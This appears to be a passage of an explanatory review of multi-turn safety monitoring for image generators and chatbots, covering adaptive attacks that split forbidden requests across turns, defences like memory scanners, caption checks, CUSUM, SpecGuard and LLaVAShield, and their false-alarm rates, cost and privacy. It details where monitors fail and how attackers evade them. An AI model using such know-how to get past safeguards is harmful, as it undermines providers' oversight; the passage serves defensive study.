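Zhao and colleagues put their defences through a harder test, using attack software that could change a request after a refusal. They ran the test on VisionFlow, their simulated generator, with OpenAI's text and image moderation as the starting point.

Besides the memory scanner, the researchers tried a caption check, in which one model writes a caption for the finished picture and a text check then screens the caption. They expected this to help because they considered text moderation more reliable than image moderation. They tested the caption check both as a replacement for OpenAI's image check and alongside it.

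| Defence | Attack success, 100 prompts | Attack success, 30 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text and image checks | 32.3% | 28.7% |
| Both checks plus the memory scanner | 27.7% | 21.3% |
| Caption check instead of the image check | 41.7% | 36.0% |
| Both checks plus the caption check | 26.7% | 24.7% |

Replacing the image check with a caption check made the system less safe. A caption describes a picture only briefly, and one that mentions "a cat with a gold ornament" gives the text check little evidence that the picture is forbidden. Adding the caption check to the image check helped, because a forbidden picture then had to pass both.

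The memory scanner worked best on the smaller prompt set and the added caption check did slightly better on the larger one, though Zhao and colleagues call the scanner the most effective of these defences. All the improvements are small for a test of this size. With 30 prompts and one run each, the standard error of a difference like the scanner's 7.4 points would be about 11 points, but averaging over several runs would lower it somewhat.

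The scanner also raised the attack's average number of messages per target, from 12.2 to 14.1 on the larger set and from 10.3 to 11.8 on the smaller one. The extra messages give a provider slightly more activity to notice, but they probably wouldn't discourage a determined user.

The researchers did not test the scanner and the added caption check together. If each removed the same proportion of successful attacks as it did alone, the rate on the larger set would fall to

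32.3% × (27.7 ÷ 32.3) × (26.7 ÷ 32.3) ≈ 22.9%.

More than a fifth of the attacks would still succeed. The modest results may be due as much to the judge as to the method, since the scanner used a general moderation tool as its judge. The general-purpose model in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* caught nearly every story from the prompts alone, but nobody rewrote those stories after a refusal, so it is unclear how much a better judge would help against an attacker who adapts.

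Zhao and colleagues also tried to detect the splitting itself by measuring perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. A prompt assembled from fragments tends to have high perplexity, so the check treated any combined request above a threshold as unsafe. However, it wrongly flagged a large share of harmless prompts that the researchers had split in the same way. The test could exaggerate this problem, since real users may write more natural follow-up messages than the splitting software did. Even so, because perplexity measures how a request is put together, a harmless request built up over several turns could score as high as one for a blocked image.

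### Adding up risk across turns

Cumulative sum detection, or CUSUM, is a standard statistical method that can keep a running total of risk scores without penalising harmless conversations simply for being long. It subtracts a small allowance at each step and never lets the total fall below zero. In its usual form, the total after turn *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is the new risk score and *k* is the allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold.

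With an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, a user can send any number of messages that score 0.05 each, and the total stays at zero. Three ambiguous turns that score 0.3 each raise the total to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, so the alarm goes off on the third turn even though no single score reached the threshold.

Accumulating scores still doesn't catch the crowned cat if each message is scored on its own. The invented scores for that conversation were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, which give totals of 0, 0.10 and 0.05. The method helps only if each score takes the earlier turns into account.

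*SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to text chatbots, where a series of messages can gradually weaken a model's refusals. Its scores come from a world model, a component that predicts how the state of the conversation will develop. When the total falls in an ambiguous range, the system simulates a hostile and a harmless continuation to estimate how vulnerable the chatbot is. This method could suit the chat model in a native image generator, which may also become less likely to refuse. It suits the cat conversation less well, because the forbidden picture can appear there without the service becoming more permissive.

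### How a rule-based monitor works

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the risk score with explicit rules about the order of events in a text conversation. Its monitor has no trained parameters. It uses 52 text-matching rules to find evidence in the messages and six more to connect a request with earlier ones. From this evidence, it determines which of 15 facts are true at each turn. Six facts concern the user's message, such as whether it states a harmful objective or requests a continuation. Seven concern the reply, and two summarise the history.

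Ten formulas then define the forbidden patterns. Four apply within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns. One of the two-turn formulas is

F(*H* ∧ X(*C* ∧ *Q*)).

F means "at some turn", X means "at the next turn" and ∧ means "and". *H* is true if the user states a harmful objective, and *C* if the user asks the model to continue. *Q* is true if the reply provides real help:

*Q* = substantive content ∧ (steps ∨ a specific method ∨ help with acting ∨ targeted content) ∧ ¬ refusal.

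Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula describes a conversation in which the user states a harmful objective and, on the next turn, asks to continue and receives substantial help.

The software turns this formula into a small machine with three states:

- **Searching:** if *H* is true, the machine moves to pending. Otherwise it stays here.
- **Pending:** if *C* and *Q* are both true, it moves to violation. If they aren't but *H* is true again, it stays pending and counts from the new turn. Otherwise it goes back to searching.
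- **Violation:** the machine stays here permanently.

A text chatbot might have a rule against helping anyone crown a cat without the owner's consent. A user says they want to crown a neighbour's cat although the neighbour has objected, and the chatbot replies with some history of crowns. The machine moves to pending. The user then writes "go on", and the chatbot drafts instructions for measuring the cat's head and cutting the metal. *C* and *Q* are now both true, so the draft would complete a violation.

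The service holds back each draft until the monitor has checked it, so the user never receives these instructions. The official record leaves out the blocked draft, and the machine stays in the "pending" state. The monitor would therefore apply the same test to another "go on", although the record does not count failed attempts. If the chatbot itself had refused, the machine would have returned to the "searching" state, and a later request could trigger an alarm only through another formula, such as one that uses the facts about the history.

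Li and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,075 conversations and compared it with four trained safety models. Those models classified one turn at a time and flagged a conversation if they flagged any turn in it. The table includes the safety model with the highest recall on each set.

| Test set | SpecGuard recall | SpecGuard false-positive rate | Best per-turn recall | That model's false-positive rate |
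|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData, English | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The gap is large, but it combines two advantages, since SpecGuard has different rules as well as access to earlier turns. A second experiment separates them better by keeping the extracted facts the same and switching the two-turn formulas off and on. With these formulas on, SpecGuard caught 172 more harmful conversations in the English SafeDialBench set but raised 14 more false alarms. By the published counts, the single-turn formulas alone caught about 88% of the harmful conversations. Most harmful conversations in these tests therefore contained a turn that was enough to trigger an alarm, although some facts about that turn may have come from earlier turns.

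*SafeDream* had a recall of 91.8% and a false-positive rate of 6.6% on SafeDialBench, and 89.7% and 8.0% on SafeMTData, according to figures that Li and colleagues reproduce from its own tests. They caution that the two systems did not receive identical inputs, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

SpecGuard can show which formula, turns and words triggered an alarm. Li and colleagues also prove that the machines follow the formulas exactly, but the proof takes the extracted facts as given, and the text-matching rules may get those wrong. An attacker who knew the rules could look for wording they don't match. The researchers acknowledge that publishing the formulas could help with evasion, but argue that defenders gain more because they can inspect and revise them. They tested SpecGuard on recorded conversations, so its recall against an attacker who adapts to the monitor is unknown.

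### When the reply is a picture

An image service can't simply install SpecGuard, because both formulas that Li and colleagues work through in detail begin with a harmful objective in the user's message. The user in the cat conversation never states one. They ask for a cat, then a crown, then a change of position, so a machine like the one above would stay in the searching state until the end.

The facts about the reply would also have to come from the picture. A vision model could detect a cat and a crown on its head, but once it has detected the crown on the cat's head, an ordinary output check could block the picture.

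A record of earlier turns becomes useful for the rule that allows crowned cats unless the owner has objected. Let *O* be a history fact that is true once the user mentions an objection, and let *W* be true when the new picture shows the cat wearing a crown. The formula

F(*O* ∧ *W*)

would catch a violation even if the objection came ten turns earlier. It would depend on the user having told the truth, and on the vision model recognising the same cat. Li and colleagues leave the extension to images, audio and video to future work.

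Huang and colleagues' detector, LLaVAShield, already checks conversations that include pictures. The model has about 7 billion parameters and receives the full dialogue, every picture in it and a list of the policies in force. It then rates the user and the assistant separately, identifies any violated policy and writes a reason for each rating.

| Detector | Recall, user | Precision, user | Recall, assistant | Precision, assistant |
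|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVAShield | 91.8% | 100% | 87.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.6% | 100% | 64.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.6% | 100% | 17.1% | 81.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | – | – | 23.3% | 78.9% |

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 100%, but the test had only 330 conversations. The published rates imply that 160 of them had a harmless user, and no false alarms in 160 cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 2%. The original harmless conversations also came from a general collection of dialogues about pictures. They were probably easier to tell apart from attacks than a harmless editing session that involved both cats and crowns.

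LLaVAShield did less well on VLGuard, an outside set of safe and unsafe inputs with pictures. Its recall was 98.7%, but its precision was 83.6% and its accuracy 86.8%, which together imply that it wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe inputs. A provider whose users' requests differed from the training material could not rely on the perfect precision from the first test.

Huang and colleagues also found evidence that a monitor should check images as well as text. When they removed the images from turns in unsafe conversations and had the target model answer the same text again, the number of replies with a high risk score fell from 652 to 411. A monitor that read only the text would have missed information that made many of the original replies riskier.

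The assistant in these conversations answers only in text, so an image service would need to add its own assistant's pictures to the record and train the detector on them. It would also need attacks designed to avoid the detector, because the test conversations came from software designed to get harmful replies from chatbots, not to evade LLaVAShield.

Another option is to train the chat model itself on whole conversations, so that it refuses the step that completes a violation. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, built 11,270 training dialogues in which one model plans an attack, another carries it out and a third responds. Their method has the model under training produce eight responses, and a separate model scores the safety of each. Turns on which the scores vary more get extra weight, according to

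*U* = variance × e^(−mean).

If four responses score 1 for safety and four score 0, the variance is 0.25, the mean is 0.5 and *U* is about 0.15. If all eight score 1, the variance and *U* are both zero. Training therefore concentrates on turns where the model is inconsistent. If all eight score 0, the variance is again zero, which makes *U* zero regardless of the second factor. Such a turn gets no more weight than one the model always handles safely, although the researchers say the second factor also deals with turns on which the model is consistently unsafe.

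Zhu and colleagues report that the method cut attack success by over 10% on two open models and also made them more helpful. These models answer questions about pictures, so the result doesn't show whether a chat model would learn to withhold an edit. A model trained this way would add little delay, but a provider should still keep a separate check for cases where the training fails.

### Reviewing conversations and accounts later

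A check that runs before the user receives a picture has to be fast. A later review can use slower models and read the whole session. It can also compare that session with others from the same account, including pictures made days apart that a monitor limited to one conversation would miss.

OpenAI reviews conversations for biological misuse and can suspend accounts as a result. It uses reasoning models with strong knowledge of biology, alongside human reviewers, to look for suspicious activity. The review also draws on results from the live image monitor, so a blocked image can count as evidence even though the user never received it. OpenAI gives no recall or false-positive rate for this review.

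A suspension comes after the pictures have left the service, so it can stop a user from making more but can't retrieve the ones already on their computer. If someone uses several accounts, the provider also has to link them before it can recognise the pattern.

Repeated alarms from one account can still be far more informative than a single alarm. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and each account has ten sessions. If false alarms are independent, only about one harmless account in 8 million would have three or more. An account with ten malicious sessions would almost certainly have at least three. If one account in 100,000 were malicious, about 99% of the accounts with three or more alarms would be malicious.

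Assuming that false alarms are independent is probably too optimistic. An illustrator who draws kings and their pets for children's books could trigger the same false alarm in every session. If one harmless account in 10,000 were like this, there would be about ten of them for every malicious account, and only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. Suspending accounts automatically after three alarms would then mostly affect harmless users. A reviewer could quickly tell them from attackers by looking at the pictures.

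### False alarms at 4 billion images a week

A check that wrongly blocks a fixed share of images affects more people as the service grows. In May, Blockchain.News' *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Drives 1.5B Weekly Creations* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 1.5 billion images a week. A check that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would have blocked about 1.5 million harmless images. At OpenAI's latest figure of 4 billion a week, the same check would block about 4 million.

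Most alarms will also be wrong if attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious, recall is 95% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. Ten million sessions would include 100 malicious ones, and the monitor would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions. The share of correct alarms is

95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%,

or about one in a hundred. Nobody outside the companies knows how common malicious sessions really are, and a higher share would improve this figure. At one in 1,000, roughly half of the alarms would be correct.

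Published monitors have false-positive rates well above the 0.1% assumed here. SpecGuard's lowest was 2.8%. At that rate, with its 98.4% recall and attacks just as rare, about one alarm in 2,850 would be correct. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms than the test did, because SafeDialBench counts a conversation as harmless if the assistant broke no rule, so some of those conversations may have been failed attacks.

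If one session in 100,000 is malicious, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be correct. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below that, a provider would need to test about 300,000 harmless sessions without a single false alarm. Li and colleagues used sets of between 1,154 and 1,634 harmless conversations each.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If a slower model with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate examined only the flagged sessions, it would still flag about 90 of the 95 malicious sessions and 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because the second model may well misjudge harmless sessions that the first misjudged.

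An alarm that is right 1% of the time is therefore good enough to trigger a second check, but not to justify suspending anyone. Blocking one edit is between these two in severity. It does the user little harm if they can appeal or continue from the last picture, and much more if they lose the rest of the session.

When the monitor runs at every turn, long editing sessions are more likely to be wrongly interrupted than short ones. If each harmless edit has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, a user who makes 20 edits has about a 2% chance of at least one wrongful block. The errors may also cluster. If a conversation contains a cat and a crown and the monitor misreads their positions, it could keep blocking requests such as "make it brighter" and "move the cushion" until the user starts again. A useful test would therefore measure how many harmless sessions produce the picture the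 user wanted, as well as how many individual messages pass.

Attackers who adapt their wording can lower the monitor's recall without changing the number of false alarms harmless users face. If recall fell from 95% to 50%, ten times as many malicious sessions would get through. Repetition also helps attackers. At 95% recall, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. They would also set off nine or ten alarms on average, so account review becomes useful if all ten attempts come from the same account.

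### Delay and privacy

SpecGuard processed 17,913 turns in 246.8 seconds on an ordinary Apple processor, an average of 13.8 milliseconds per turn. Four processes were running at once, so one turn may take about 55 milliseconds of processing. Either delay would be hard to notice compared with the time it takes to generate a picture.

Monitors that use a large model cost more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that writing a description before every image is inefficient. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn also does more work as the session grows. Over 20 turns it reads

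1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210

turns' worth of material, compared with 20 for a per-turn check. A provider can reduce this by storing intermediate results. SpecGuard avoids most of it, because each machine keeps its current state and needs only the facts from the newest turn.

Checks also differ in when they run. A combined-request check can stop a forbidden image before the service uses any computing power to draw it. SpecGuard's method of holding back a draft would require a finished picture, so the service would use computing power on images that nobody receives. Running the request monitor while the image model draws would hide most of the delay, but the service would have to withhold any interim picture until the monitor finished.

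A provider that monitors a whole conversation also has to keep it, which may include messages and photographs that the user would rather have deleted. To know how the user made a picture saved for later conversations, the provider would have to keep the earlier conversation too, or at least a record of what the monitor found in it.

Human review is the most intrusive part. If the average session produced four images, 4 billion images would mean a billion sessions a week and, at the rates above, about a million false alarms. Reading each flagged session for two minutes would take more than 800 full-time reviewers, and 99 of every 100 conversations they read would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. With the second automated check, about 16 reviewers would be enough, but roughly half of the conversations they read would still belong to innocent users.

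A provider could protect privacy by storing only the monitor's conclusions, for example that the user mentioned an objection in turn 2. A monitor like SpecGuard could keep working from this short record. But if the monitor had misclassified turn 2, neither the user nor a reviewer could show the mistake without the original message. Keeping the relevant messages for a limited appeal period, and deleting the rest, would let a user challenge a block without the provider storing every conversation indefinitely.
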